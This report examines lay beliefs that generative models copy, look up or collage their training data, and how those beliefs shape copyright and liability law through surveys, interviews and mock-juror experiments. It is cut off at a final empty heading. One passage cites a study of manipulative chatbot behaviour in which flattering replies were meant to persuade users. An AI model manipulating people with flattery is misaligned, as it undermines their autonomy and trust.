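# Lay beliefs about how generative models work and their influence on AI liability law

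## How generative models produce output, and which legal questions depend on it

Generative artificial intelligence systems produce text, images, music, video or computer code in response to a request. Examples include ChatGPT, a chatbot from OpenAI, and Midjourney, a service that turns written descriptions into pictures. Developers build these systems by running a training algorithm over very large collections of existing material, including books, news articles and photographs that other people own. Many people who know this suppose that the finished system copies from its training data whenever it answers. On this view, called the copying belief in this report, every output is a stored work or an assembly of stored works.

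The belief that generative models copy their training data is partly right, because they do reproduce some of it. It matters in law because courts and legislatures are deciding who is liable when an output repeats a protected work, defames someone or depicts a crime, and several of those decisions depend on how the model produces its output.

### Folk theories

A folk theory is an informal, often unspoken explanation of how a technology works that guides what people think and do about it. People of any level of education can hold one. The psychologist Lin (2026) writes in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that researchers and policymakers hold informal accounts of the systems behind chatbots alongside technical ones.

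Some of these accounts began as careful arguments. In 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots", as shorthand for a broad critique that covered the models' size, the sources of their data, the harms of synthetic text, and the claim that models stitch together word sequences without regard to meaning. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) describes the phrase as a popular mental model that people now apply even to systems quite unlike those the 2021 paper discussed. According to GenLaw's *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* (2023), which came out of a meeting of computer scientists and lawyers, machine-learning experts themselves talk of models that "learn" or "make collages", so a legislator can pick up a folk theory from an expert witness.

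Some evidence suggests that lay theories of how generative models work affect whom people hold responsible. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of manipulative chatbot behaviour, some participants read a flattering reply as the system's attempt to persuade them, while others insisted that it was only predicting text. The study links these explanations to participants' judgements of responsibility. It concerns manipulation, however, and the same link for copying would still need separate evidence.

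### Training, weights and generation

Language models are trained to predict the next word in a text. Software first splits the training text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model receives the start of a passage and returns a probability for every token that might follow. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2025), an article on copyright and how these systems are made, uses the example "In the summer, I like to go to the beach". The model receives "In" and has to predict "the", then receives "In the" and has to predict "summer", and so on to the end of the sentence.

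The training algorithm then measures the error and adjusts the weights, the numbers that set how strongly the parts of the network act on one another. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token. If the model gave "beach" a probability of 0.20, the error is about 1.61, and an adjustment that raises the probability to 0.25 reduces the error to about 1.39. The algorithm makes an enormous number of these small adjustments across the whole body of text. Developers usually then adjust the same weights in a shorter round of training on sample instructions and people's ratings of the model's replies. After that, they freeze the weights.

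A trained model consists of a set of numbers, called weights, and the code to run it. Google's PaLM, an older language model, has 540 billion weights. The training text is not distributed with the weights.

The software passes the user's request to the model, which returns probabilities for the next token. A separate rule picks one token, adds it to the text and sends the lengthened text back through the model. For example, "beach" and "pool" might be about equally likely to follow "In the summer, I like to go to the", and "slopes" much less likely. The rule usually involves some chance, so the same request can produce different answers. Lin distinguishes the one sample a user sees from the range of possible continuations the model has learned. A single alarming output proves that the model can produce it but is little evidence of how often it will.

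Many image generators, including Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, use a different method called diffusion. The training data are pairs of pictures and captions, and LAION-5B, a collection widely used until recently, holds billions of them. For each pair, the software adds visual noise to the picture step by step until it looks like television static. A neural network then removes the noise a little at a time, and the software adjusts the network's weights according to how well the result matches the original picture. To make a new image, the system starts from pure noise, treats the user's request as the caption of an unknown picture, and applies the network repeatedly until an image emerges, without opening any training picture.

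Retrieval is a product feature that fetches documents when a user asks a question and supplies them to the model as input. Lin separates three places where a chatbot's information can be: the weights, the text the model is currently processing (the context), and outside stores such as databases and user profiles. Retrieval adds material from an outside store to the context without changing the weights. Lin cites a gain of between 32.6 and 49.0 per cent on FreshQA, a test of factual accuracy, when developers added retrieval to OpenAI's GPT-4.

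### Three forms of the copying belief, and its opposite

In the lookup version, the model fetches a stored answer or image. For example, someone who asks a chatbot for a pancake recipe may assume that it found a recipe page and pasted in the text. That assumption is reasonable enough when retrieval is switched on, since the product may have done nearly that, but it is wrong without retrieval. *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* discusses the related idea that a language model is a "noisy search engine" and grants that both give information in reply to a plain question. But without retrieval, a language model has only its weights and no entries to look up as a search engine does, so a typical answer blends what many documents contained.

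One lay belief is that a generative model makes collages, cutting up stored works and joining the pieces. Someone who holds this belief might suppose that a generated picture of a cat in a striped hat combines a cat from one photograph with a hat from another. Lee and colleagues consider this misleading because the system does not refer back to individual works while generating, and much of what it has learned concerns style and structure at a more abstract level than any excerpt. They add that nobody selects and arranges the pieces, as a collage artist does. They accept, however, that an output can look like a collage of several training images, which helps explain why the belief persists.

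Backward inference means concluding that something was in a model's training data because the model can produce it. For example, a novelist finds that a chatbot can name her minor characters and concludes that the developer trained it on her book. Such inferences are sometimes sound. Lee and colleagues asked Midjourney for "an adventurous archaeologist with a whip and a fedora" and got a man who closely resembled Indiana Jones, though the prompt named neither him nor his films. It is hard to believe that the training data contained nothing derived from those films. The novelist's inference is weaker. GPT-4 could fill in missing character names in quotations from copyrighted books, which Lee and colleagues treat as highly suggestive of training on those books but not proof, since plot summaries could have supplied the names. Text in a model's output may also have come from retrieval or from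 the user's own request.

The opposite belief, the learning analogy, is that a model learns from works much as a human reader or artist does. People express it by comparing an image generator to an art student who has spent years in museums. Both do acquire skill by imitating examples, but the mechanisms differ. GenLaw's report notes that enlarging a model, a standard way to improve it, has no parallel in a child's development. The analogy also offers less legal protection than people who use it may expect. A US court held George Harrison liable because his song "My Sweet Lord" copied a melody that he did not consciously remember.

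### What the belief gets right

Lin's taxonomy lists six misconceptions and the truth in each. On the belief that "LLMs just memorize the training data", Lin accepts that models compress their training data and sometimes repeat it word for word, especially boilerplate and famous passages. The error is to treat the model as a giant lookup table. This confuses the weights, the context and external stores, and leads people to assume that any output is copied text. Lin adds that the mistake hides genuine recombination and draws attention away from the specific places where memorisation is a real risk. The remedy is to check whether a given output matches a training item. Lin's article is an argument and reports no new data, so its claim that most outputs are recombinations depends on experiments by others.

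*The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024), an essay written for lawyers, defines memorisation more exactly. A model has memorised a piece of training data when someone can reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that specific piece. Extraction is when a user deliberately recovers such a copy, and regurgitation is when one appears in an output, whatever the user intended. On this account, memorisation happens during training, and training text repeated in an output comes from something already in the weights.

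The two sides dispute that timing. When the New York Times showed GPT-4 continuing its articles almost word for word for hundreds of words, OpenAI replied that the newspaper had manipulated the system. The economist Tyler Cowen made the same point by joking that anyone who measured a toothpick precisely enough, and converted the length to binary and then to English, could find any article in it. Cooper and Grimmelmann answer that a model differs from a toothpick because training has put features of the articles into it. This seems right for works that a model has memorised. Someone would already need the whole article to work out where to measure the toothpick, whereas GPT-4 supplied hundreds of words that were not in the request. The argument does not extend to the rest of the training data, and Cooper and Grimmelmann acknowledge that much of what models do is generalise. After finishing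 the essay, Cooper joined Microsoft, a defendant in the newspaper's suit, but the essay's central conclusion does not favour Microsoft.

### Legal questions that depend on the mechanism

- Is the model itself a copy? US copyright law counts as a copy any material object from which a person can perceive or reproduce a work, with a machine's help if necessary. Cooper and Grimmelmann conclude that a model is a copy of what it has memorised, whereas the lookup version would make it a copy of everything in the training data and a strict learning analogy a copy of nothing.
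- Does an output infringe? The US test is substantial similarity, which asks whether one work takes enough protected expression from another. Courts apply it one work at a time, so an output that owes a little to millions of works may infringe none of them.
- Did the developer use the work at all? A claimant has to prove copying, often by showing that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works are alike. Developers often keep their training data secret, which makes backward inference tempting and has led to proposals for a presumption of use, a rule that treats a work as used unless the developer proves otherwise.
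- Is the output someone else's content? US law largely shields online services from liability for what other people post. A chatbot that merely looked up strangers' words would have a better claim to that shield than one that composes its own sentences.
- Does a synthetic image involve a real victim? Laws against images of child sexual abuse rest in large part on the harm to the child photographed, and if generators pasted photographs together, a synthetic image could contain a real child. If they do not, prosecutors need another ground, although investigators did find abuse images among the pictures that LAION-5B linked to.

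### How to tell whether a belief influenced a law

A rule can be consistent with the copying belief without having been influenced by it. For example, someone who thinks models paste from their training data could support a duty to publish a list of that data, but so could someone who accepts the account above and wants authors to be able to negotiate licences. Three kinds of evidence can show whether the belief influenced a rule.

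Three tests can help show whether a law rests on the belief that models assemble output as a collage of existing works. The first looks at the law's text. A statute requiring developers to name the works from which each output was assembled would presuppose that belief, because the duty makes little sense otherwise. The second looks at the reasons a sponsor or judge gave in a speech, committee report or opinion. These are more direct evidence, but people use "collage" loosely, as engineers do, and a speaker who likes the word may have supported the rule for other reasons. The third asks whether the rule has an adequate justification without the belief. This requires judgement about what is adequate, and it answers the slightly different question of whether the rule would deserve to survive once everyone understood the technology. A law can easily pass this test even if the people who voted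 for it were mistaken.

Lin's own examples show how demanding the tests are. The academic publisher SAGE warns authors that language models "could inadvertently reproduce significant text chunks from existing sources", and Lin takes this to reinforce the belief that models work like lookup tables. This is thin evidence, because the warning is true as worded, Lin quotes nobody who drafted it, and plagiarism gives a publisher good reason to issue it however the model works. Lin has a stronger objection that SAGE's policy has too little about paraphrase and borrowed arguments, which a check for matching text would miss.

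## Surveys and interviews: what the public and legislators believe

The copying belief can influence a law only if the people who draft, vote for or apply that law hold it, or answer to voters who do. In early August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a think tank in Washington, and the polling firm Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 American adults about AI. They weighted the answers to match the national population, and the margin of error was 3.2 percentage points. Asked what a chatbot does when it replies to a prompt, 45 per cent of respondents chose "looking up the exact answer in a database", 21 per cent chose following a script of prewritten responses, and 6 per cent chose a person in the background writing the reply. Only 28 per cent chose the accurate answer, that the chatbot guesses which words should come next from patterns it has learned.

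Regular users did no better. According to *How do people think AI works?* (2026), an academic's reanalysis of the full dataset, 27 per cent of them chose the accurate answer and 44 per cent chose the database answer. Using chatbots does not seem to correct the mistake, perhaps because the conversation looks the same however the system generates its replies.

The 45 per cent who think a chatbot looks up its answers in a database do not necessarily think it copies other people's works. The pollsters also asked how AI systems learn to write, and only 39 per cent answered that the systems read huge amounts of text from books, websites and articles. A third thought that programmers wrote down rules for writing, and 23 per cent thought that people typed in answers to millions of questions. Someone who believes in both the database and the typed-in answers thinks the chatbot fetches replies written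 by the company's own workers, and so has no reason to suspect it of copying novelists or newspapers. The reanalysis does not cross-tabulate the two questions, so the share of people who think chatbots look up other people's works, which is the belief that matters for copyright, could be well below 45 per cent.

### The effect of a "not sure" option

A similar question drew very different answers two years earlier, in a quiz that 5,101 American adults took in May 2023. The question was how large language models such as ChatGPT come up with answers. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 127 Internet Topline* (2023) gives the results.

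| Answer chosen | Searchlight Institute, August 2025 | Pew Research Center, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Produces words from learned patterns (accurate) | 28% | 32% |
| Looks up the exact answer in a database | 45% | not offered |
| Searches the internet and summarises the top results | not offered | 9% |
| Uses a prewritten script or response | 21% | 4% |
| A human writes each answer | 6% | not offered |
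| Randomly rearranges keywords from the question | not offered | 3% |
| Not sure | apparently not offered | 53% |

About three in ten people chose the accurate answer in each survey. Pew told people to select "Not sure" if they did not know, and more than half did. The shares for Searchlight's four answers add up to 100 per cent, so its respondents apparently had to choose one.

Random guessing would not produce the database figure. If Pew's unsure respondents had spread themselves evenly over the four answers, each answer would have gained about 13 points, putting the accurate answer at about 45 per cent and internet search at about 22 per cent. Searchlight found something close to the reverse. People who are unsure and have to choose probably lean towards lookup, as one would expect if they held an unspoken folk theory.

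Wording may account for part of the gap too. Pew's accurate option mentioned patterns learned "from text pulled from the internet", which people who imagine a live search could also accept. Searchlight's accurate option described the chatbot as "guessing", which may put off people who have had good answers from one. Opinion could also have shifted over two years in which chatbots changed a great deal. The 45 per cent is best read as the share of Americans who choose lookup when a quiz asks them to pick an answer. Fewer would say so unprompted, but it is hard to tell how many fewer from two quizzes with different options.

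Neither quiz offered copying from training data as an answer. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) describes one that did, with "By copying text it has been exposed to" and "By using search engines" as separate wrong answers. But the experimenters gave it only to participants who had just received an explanation of how language models work, to check that the explanation had worked, so it gives no estimate of what people believed beforehand.

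Knowing that chatbots make mistakes is also a poor guide to how a person thinks they work. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 American adults, 70 per cent of whom said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. If both this sample and Searchlight's represent the country, at least 15 per cent of adults believe that chatbots make mistakes and also that they look up exact answers. The two beliefs are compatible, since a database can contain errors.

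### Explanations in people's own words

In *A Survey of AI Misconception and Adoption Among Indonesian K-12 Teachers*, Aji, Amriani and colleagues (2026) used an open question, which avoids suggesting an answer, to ask schoolteachers what ChatGPT does between receiving an instruction and giving an answer. They collected replies from September to November 2025 and kept 130 after discarding two that appeared to be AI-written. About 28 teachers (21.5 per cent) described a search of the internet or a database, one of them as "looking for information from the data center he has". About 90 gave replies too vague to describe a mechanism, for example that ChatGPT processes the instruction and produces text. Six used technical terms, and six said the system learns its users' habits.

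The researchers recruited the teachers through professional contacts, and three in five worked in one province, West Java, so the figures are not national estimates. A language model sorted the replies into themes, although its choices matched human judgement in 95.6 per cent of a sample the researchers checked. With those reservations, the pattern resembles Pew's more than Searchlight's. When people have to produce an explanation instead of recognising one, a minority say the model looks up answers, and the largest group offers no explanation.

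Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?*, interviewed 19 ChatGPT users about privacy and asked them how the system produces its replies. Four described it as a kind of magic, in which a message goes in and an answer comes out. Eight described what the researchers called a "super searcher", which searches for keywords on the internet or in a database and then combines what it finds. Six, all with technical backgrounds, described a single trained model that generates each word in sequence. The researchers labelled this account, the most accurate one, "stochastic parrot", a phrase that began as a criticism of language models.

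The same interviews covered memorisation, which is the true part of the belief that models copy. Only three of the 19 participants raised it before the interviewers did, and one of those three was a "super searcher". She hesitated to let ChatGPT review her short stories, because it might produce new work based on them. After the interviewers explained memorisation to the other 16, four became more worried and most did not. Some could not imagine how it would happen, because they thought the company used their messages only to judge the quality of replies. People who believe that a chatbot looks things up therefore do not necessarily expect it to repeat what it was trained on. They probably think of the stored material as public information, which would not obviously include a private person's writing.

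### Image generators and the collage version

People's accounts of image generators come closer to the collage version. Visitors to a public science event in Finland in 2022 received flyers inviting them to complete an online survey at home, and 35 did. *Perceptions and Realities of Text-to-Image Generation* (Oppenlaender, Silvennoinen and colleagues, 2023) reports that 13 (37 per cent) described something like a search engine and 11 (31 per cent) described mixing or combining existing images. Eight had some understanding of the technology. Four explicitly distinguished training, when the system learns from pictures, from its later use.

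Several participants described search and mixing as steps in one process, so lookup and collage are often a single belief, at least for pictures. One thought that the systems "use Google or other search engines" and combine the best results. Another imagined a huge database of labelled photographs. Asked for a cat on a table, the system would take a picture of a vase on a table and replace the vase with a photograph of a cat. This is an almost pure version of the collage belief, and it implies that every part of an output has an identifiable source.

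The percentages from the Finnish survey are uncertain. In a group of 35, each reply accounts for almost three percentage points. Students made up 69 per cent of the sample, one researcher coded all the replies, and a single reply could count under more than one theme. The paper also attributes nearly the same sentence, about fetching images from a repository and merging them, to two different participants. The paper may have misattributed a reply, or the two participants may have shared an answer.

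A later study, *How Creatives Approach GenAI Image Generation* (Liu, Kwan and colleagues, 2026), had similar results with 17 visual artists and hobbyists. Ten said they understood the inner workings of image generators. When participants explained those workings, five described a tool that searches for online images and combines them, and five described one that retrieves results from an existing dataset. The paper does not report how many of those who claimed to understand gave one of these mistaken explanations, but in a group of 17 there must have been at least three.

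Experienced users were again no more accurate. Five of the 17 people had used image generators ten times or more, and four of those five described image generation as search or retrieval, including one with a background in computer science. None of the three people who had never used an image generator described it that way. The sample is far too small to show that use makes people worse at explaining how these tools work, but the result is consistent with Searchlight's finding that regular users are no better than other people at saying what a chatbot does when it replies.

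Three of the participants who described image generation as search or retrieval blamed the request when a picture came out badly, and one of them said the AI had "tried its best". Someone who thinks the tool fetches whatever the user describes could easily reach that conclusion. The same reasoning might lead a juror to blame the user for an infringing picture, although the researchers asked only about disappointing ones.

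### Metaphors for copying and for learning

The largest body of evidence comes from metaphors. For *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) recruited 12,933 Americans through Prolific, a paid survey site. Between May 2023 and August 2024, except for a few months, participants completed the sentence "AI is like" with the metaphor they thought best described how AI works. The researchers grouped the 11,790 usable metaphors into 20 types, first with clustering software and then by hand.

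Four of the metaphor types relate to the belief that AI copies existing work. Nine per cent of the metaphors compared AI to a search engine and 5 per cent to a library or encyclopedia. Three per cent described a synthesiser that combines elements into something new, such as a chef with ingredients. Only 0.5 per cent, or 57 people, called AI a thief, one of whom said it presents other people's writing and drawings as its own original work. Together these come to 17.5 per cent, which is a generous count because combining elements into something new is not copying. The accusation of theft is therefore much rarer in people's first thoughts about AI than its prominence in public argument would suggest. There was no consistent trend, as search-engine and synthesiser metaphors became less common over the period and library metaphors became more common.

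The learning analogy was about as popular. Ten per cent of the metaphors compared AI to a brain and 4 per cent to a child, including one participant's child that "absorbs and learns from those around it" and eventually creates things on its own. Some of the brain metaphors were about intelligence rather than learning, so this count is generous as well. Still, the public does not appear to have settled on copying as its picture of AI. Many people compare it to tools, assistants, robots or genies, which imply no particular view of what happens to the training data.

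A metaphor is weaker evidence of belief than an answer to a direct question. The researchers told participants that accuracy did not matter and asked about AI in general. A person who writes that AI is like a library may mean only that it knows a lot.

Online panels may also overrepresent AI users. For *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) used Prolific to survey 2,002 British adults in December 2025, matched to the population on age, gender and region. Almost 93 per cent had used a language model, compared with 58 per cent of the British public in a 2026 Ipsos survey for the BBC that they cite. Nearly 59 per cent of their respondents had a degree. Cheng and colleagues report that their American sample matched the population on education, but it could still contain unusually many AI users. In the Searchlight poll, use made little difference to beliefs about how a chatbot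 replies, but frequent users were more likely than non-users to know how AI systems learn to write. A sample with too many users could therefore overstate how well the public understands training.

Cheng and colleagues studied metaphors partly because earlier psychology experiments had linked them to views on policy. People who read about crime as a virus infecting a city were more inclined to support rehabilitation, while those who read about it as a beast were more inclined to support punishment. The experimenters supplied those metaphors, but participants in the AI study thought of their own, so Cheng and colleagues could show only that metaphors are associated with attitudes. Age, gender, ethnicity, time and AI use explained 12 per cent of the variation in people's trust in AI. Adding the type of metaphor and the researchers' scores for how warm, competent and human-like it made AI seem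 raised this to 21 per cent. People who called AI a thief trusted it less. The study measured trust in AI and willingness to use it, but not support for any law.

### When "it looks it up" is true

Many people who say that a chatbot looks things up are correctly describing what it did, because current products combine generation with search, though Lin cites user studies in which people confuse the two. *Puzzled By ChatGPT?* (2026), an educational jigsaw puzzle with explanatory cards, notes that the answer a model generates may differ from the one it finds by searching through a browser.

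Many people also use these products mainly to look things up. In an Ipsos (2026) survey of 1,032 American AI users, 80 per cent had used AI to look up information or get recommendations, compared with 55 per cent for advice or learning and 53 per cent for brainstorming. Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries* (2026) found that 60 per cent of adults read the AI-written summaries that appear above search results.

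In *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 21 people go through the steps of booking a hotel with ChatGPT and draw where their data went. All 21 drew the chatbot passing the request to a plug-in, an added service from the travel company Expedia. The participants were right about how the chatbot got its list of hotels, but the researchers did not ask them how the model composes its sentences.

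This makes some of the quiz results harder to interpret. In 2023 Pew counted "Search the internet and summarize what the top results say" as a wrong answer, but it would now fairly describe how a chatbot answers many questions. The Indonesian researchers asked about ChatGPT as a product, in a year when it could search the web, and classified every mention of internet search as a misconception, so some of those teachers may have been right. Searchlight's option is still mostly inaccurate, because even a chatbot that has just searched the web usually writes a new reply instead of fetching an exact answer.

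A better survey question would specify which system it is about. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 non-experts with items about a chatbot that cannot search the web. A wrong answer to such an item reveals something about how the person thinks the model works, because retrieval is ruled out as an explanation.

The same ambiguity affects opinion on policy. *Many Americans think generative AI programs should credit the sources* reports a Pew finding that 54 per cent of Americans say programs such as ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E need to credit the sources they rely on to produce their responses. Another 14 per cent say they do not need to, and about a third are unsure. The question presupposes that each response relies on sources the program could name. A program often can name them when it draws on retrieved web pages, but seldom can when it answers from its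 weights alone. Respondents may have been thinking of retrieved pages, the training data, or fairness to authors. The result shows wide sympathy for a duty to give credit, but it does not show that the belief in copying is the reason.

### Backward inference

The researchers asked how a system works, but none of these studies measured backward inference, the step from a model's output to a conclusion about its training data. The closest example is an anecdote from one of Zhang and colleagues' participants. He typed a classmate's name into a program that used GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, and it completed the classmate's school identification number. He took this as a leak of memorised data and became more careful about what he told ChatGPT. He may have been right, but coding assistants also read the files a user has open, and his account does not rule out that source.

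Liu and colleagues describe another kind of reasoning from results to causes, citing research that artists often look at a picture and then work out which part of their request or which setting produced it. Those artists are drawing conclusions about their own instructions, and they may not be as ready to draw conclusions about the training data. A direct test would show people an output, such as a recognisable character or a paragraph in a novelist's style, and ask how likely it is that the original was in the training data. The experimenters could vary whether the chatbot had web access and whether summaries of the work were widely available, to see if people consider other explanations for the resemblance. The results would matter for rules on proof, because a presumption of use may seem more natural to people who already treat resemblance as evidence of training.

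### Legislators

These studies recruited members of the public, teachers, students, artists and users of AI products, but not legislators, so they are only indirect evidence of what lawmakers believe. Lin counts policymakers among the people who hold folk theories, but reports no survey of them. A lawmaker's remarks in a hearing are more direct evidence, though a staff member or lobbyist may have supplied the wording.

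In the public surveys, younger people and college graduates tended to give better answers. According to Pew Research Center's *What Americans Know About AI, Cybersecurity and Big Tech* (2023), 45 per cent of adults under 30 knew how language models work, compared with 15 per cent of those aged 65 and over. In the Searchlight data, older people tended to think that programmers had written rules for the system to follow, while college graduates were more likely than others to know that AI systems learn from large amounts of text. Many legislators are both older and university-educated, so these findings point in different directions for them. The clearest difference in Zhang and colleagues' interviews was technical training, which few legislators have, although some of their advisers do.

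Legislators can also ask experts to explain the technology, which people answering a poll cannot. It is uncertain whether a short explanation would replace a lookup theory with a better one. Sixteen of the 17 artists and hobbyists in Liu and colleagues' study said a simple illustrated guide helped them understand how an image generator interprets a request, but this was their own impression. Lincroft and colleagues compared two interactive teaching tools and found no detectable difference in what people knew afterwards. They also describe an earlier experiment that compared interactive lessons, static versions of the same lessons and no lesson. Interactive lessons improved people's understanding of fairness, diversity and data representation, but scores on the topic of language models fell in every group, including the group with no lesson.

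Explanations can teach the wrong theory. An early version of Liu and colleagues' guide showed a picture of a living room where users could click dots on the sofa and the rug to see each object's attributes. Two computer-vision researchers who reviewed it warned that users might conclude that the system reasons object by object, when it actually learns patterns across large numbers of images. The designers rewrote the guide. An expert witness who uses a similar diagram to explain an image generator to a committee could strengthen its members' belief that the generator makes collages.

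## Experiments with mock jurors: does AI involvement change findings of infringement?

Jurors can act on the belief that generative models copy more directly than legislators can. In the United States, juries often decide whether one work infringes another, and they are supposed to rely partly on their own impressions as ordinary members of the audience.

### The ordinary observer

Besides proving copying, a copyright owner has to show substantial similarity. Lee and colleagues quote a common version of the test, which is whether an ordinary observer who was not looking for differences "would be disposed to overlook them". They call the question frustrating because, except in clear cases, a jury usually decides it, and one jury's answer gives little guidance about the next. Many courts divide the test into two parts, and the owner has to succeed on both. *RLCP* (2024), a paper on training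 image generators to avoid protected works, describes an "extrinsic" part, which compares specific expressive elements, and an "intrinsic" part, which concerns the overall impression on an ordinary audience.

The ordinary-observer standard dates from *Arnstein v. Porter* (1946), so the belief that generative models copy played no part in its adoption, but that belief can influence verdicts under the standard. In *Is the Lay Audience Real or Fake?*, Edward Lee and Andrew Moshirnia point out that jurors seldom look at two works as an ordinary audience would, because lawyers and expert witnesses direct them to the alleged similarities. They proposed an experiment to test whether this makes people find substantial similarity more often. Learning that a machine made a picture could have a similar effect on jurors who think that image generators make collages, since they might look harder for borrowed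 pieces.

### Identical pictures, different creators

Avery and Schuster (2025), in *AI Artists on the Stand*, tested whether people judge the same picture differently when they think AI made it. In July 2023 they recruited Americans through Prolific and kept the 397 who passed two attention checks. Participants read about Jessica Cassatt, an emerging painter, and a large company that wanted pictures for an advertising campaign. One group read that the company hired a freelance designer, and the other that it used an AI art generator. In both versions the company asked for images in Cassatt's style, and the designer or generator produced ten, building on a "broad art knowledge base, which included Jessica's paintings". The company published one of them and Cassatt sued.

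Participants then saw Cassatt's picture and the company's. The researchers swapped the two pictures for some participants and used a different pair for others, so that the features of one image could not explain the result. The instructions said that infringement requires substantial similarity, that copyright does not protect an artist's style, and that two works with only a style in common are not substantially similar. Participants rated their agreement with several statements from 0 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree), and also rated the pictures. The table gives the average scores.

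| Question | July 2023: designer | July 2023: AI | October 2023: designer | October 2023: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The works are substantially similar | 2.60 | 3.32 | 2.29 | 2.92 |
| I would sue if I were the artist | 2.50 | 3.36 | 2.09 | 2.92 |
| As a juror I would find infringement | 2.35 | 3.20 | 1.95 | 2.77 |
| How much the pictures resemble each other | 3.81 | 4.10 | not asked | not asked |
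| The new image took more effort than the original | 2.32 | 1.19 | not asked | not asked |
| Making the new image was ethical | 2.88 | 2.12 | not asked | not asked |
| Using it was a fair business practice | 2.91 | 2.05 | not asked | not asked |

The AI group scored between 0.72 and 0.86 points higher on the three legal questions, and chance alone would produce gaps that large less than once in a thousand times. Each gap is about 0.4 of a standard deviation, which psychologists would consider between a small and a medium effect. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one from the AI group would be more inclined to find infringement roughly three times in five. The creator's identity, together with participants' age, gender, race and familiarity with AI and art, explained only about 7 per cent of the variation in answers.

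The results on remedies were more mixed. On a scale from 1 (no penalty) to 4 (damages and a court order to stop), the AI group averaged 2.51 and the designer group 2.13. The AI group also agreed more strongly (3.81 versus 3.38) that the infringement was wilful, which can increase damages under US law. When participants could award up to $30,000, the AI group awarded $7,719 on average, 30 per cent more than the designer group's $5,931, but the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

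Avery and Schuster repeated the experiment in October 2023 with 204 new participants. They replaced the large company with a small business, in case people had been reacting to big companies using AI, and asked only the three legal questions. They also used a single pair of pictures without swapping them, so this version was slightly less well controlled. The gaps were nearly the same size, between 0.63 and 0.83 points, and all three were statistically significant.

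The University of Georgia news article *AI art may lead to more lawsuits* reports that most of the AI group were ready to find the company liable, but Avery and Schuster published averages, which do not show a majority. The AI group's average on infringement was barely above the midpoint of 3 in July and below it in October. AI involvement made people more willing to find infringement, but a typical participant still did not clearly support the weak claim.

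### A simulated lawsuit between two artists

In *The AI Penalty* (2024), Lee and Moshirnia reached the same conclusion with a different design. Their questionnaire, Monash University's *Art Appreciation* (2024), presented three disputes, each between two artists. Participants rated each picture for artistic merit and for how much they liked it, then imagined themselves as jurors. Some decided whether the second work infringed the first, and were told to judge similarity as an "ordinary, reasonable viewer" would. Others decided whether the second artist had made a fair use, a defence that permits some copying. Everyone answered yes or no and rated their confidence from 1 to 10.

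In some versions, the second artist had painted the work, and in others the artist had made it with an AI program. When participants thought the same work came from AI, they rated it lower for artistic merit, were significantly more likely to find that it infringed, and were significantly less likely to accept that it was fair use. Lee and Moshirnia call the effect on verdicts an "AI litigation penalty".

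The two versions differed in more than the label. In one AI dispute, jurors were told that the artist had typed instructions for "a surreal scene depicting figures and flowers". A painter's version would contain no such detail, and some jurors may have taken the typing as a sign of little work. In the AI disputes over that picture and over a portrait of a couple in formal dress, jurors were told that the second artist knew of the first artist's work, but not that the program had trained on it. Jurors who held the copying belief could have assumed that it had. The belief could therefore have influenced answers more under this questionnaire's wording than under Avery and Schuster's, in which both groups learned that the creator knew the paintings.

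The defendant in these copyright experiments was the company or artist who used the AI, not its developer, so the results do not show whether jurors would be equally hard on a developer such as OpenAI or Midjourney.

### Patents and trade secrets

The same penalty appears in patent law, where the belief that AI copies should matter much less. In a hypothetical patent dispute from Schuster and Avery's *When machines invent* (2026), participants were more likely to find infringement, and awarded higher damages, when AI had designed the product than when human engineers had. Someone who independently invents a patented device still infringes the patent, so believing that AI copies would give a juror no legal reason to decide against its user.

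Rutgers University summarises an experiment by Hrdy, Avery and Schuster on a trade secret case. In the scenario, a competitor extracted secrets from a company's website, using either AI or a team of workers doing the same thing by hand. When the competitor used AI, 73.3 per cent of participants held the competitor liable, compared with 60.3 per cent when people did the work. Both groups knew that the competitor had taken the information, so beliefs about whether the AI copied cannot easily explain the 13-point gap.

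However, trade secret law may invite this reaction, because it asks whether the defendant obtained the secret by improper means, and a company can foresee and block manual copying more easily than an advanced automated tool. AI involvement could therefore be a legitimate consideration in a trade secret case, though it should not affect a juror's judgment of how similar two pictures are. In Foley & Lardner's *Nikhil Pradhan Explores Jury Perceptions of AI in Trade Secret Disputes*, the lawyer Nikhil Pradhan suggests that the result may also reflect a broader anxiety about automation.

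### Who deserves the credit

Lay people's views on who owns AI art are a different kind of evidence. In *Public Opinions About Copyright for AI-Generated Art*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Redmiles (2025) held a competition with 432 participants. Some made pictures with an image generator, some judged them, and some did both. The ten best entries won money and a place in an online exhibition, so the judgements had real consequences. Participants also said who should count as each picture's author and who should have the right to display and copy it.

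Participants most often named the person who had used the generator and the artists whose work had gone into training it. They were less likely to name the AI model or the company that developed it. People might support the training artists because they think a generated picture contains pieces of those artists' work. They might also know that it doesn't, but think artists deserve a share of what their work made possible. Lima and colleagues interpret the support as a matter of fairness, and suggest considering licensing and other ways to pay the artists.

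People who treat the user as an author would plausibly also hold the user responsible when the picture infringes, which fits the penalty in the mock-juror experiments. Lima and colleagues found that people who had made pictures were less likely than those who judged them to call the maker an author. They suggest that makers may have realised that authorship can bring liability as well as rewards.

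The results on effort appear to conflict. Lima and colleagues' participants thought that making art with AI takes creativity and effort, though not necessarily skill. Avery and Schuster's participants strongly disagreed that the AI image had taken more effort than the original. However, Avery and Schuster asked for a comparison with a painter's work, and many of Lima and colleagues' participants had just made a picture themselves. If that experience raises people's opinion of the effort involved, the penalty could shrink as more jurors use image generators.

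### Who gets the blame

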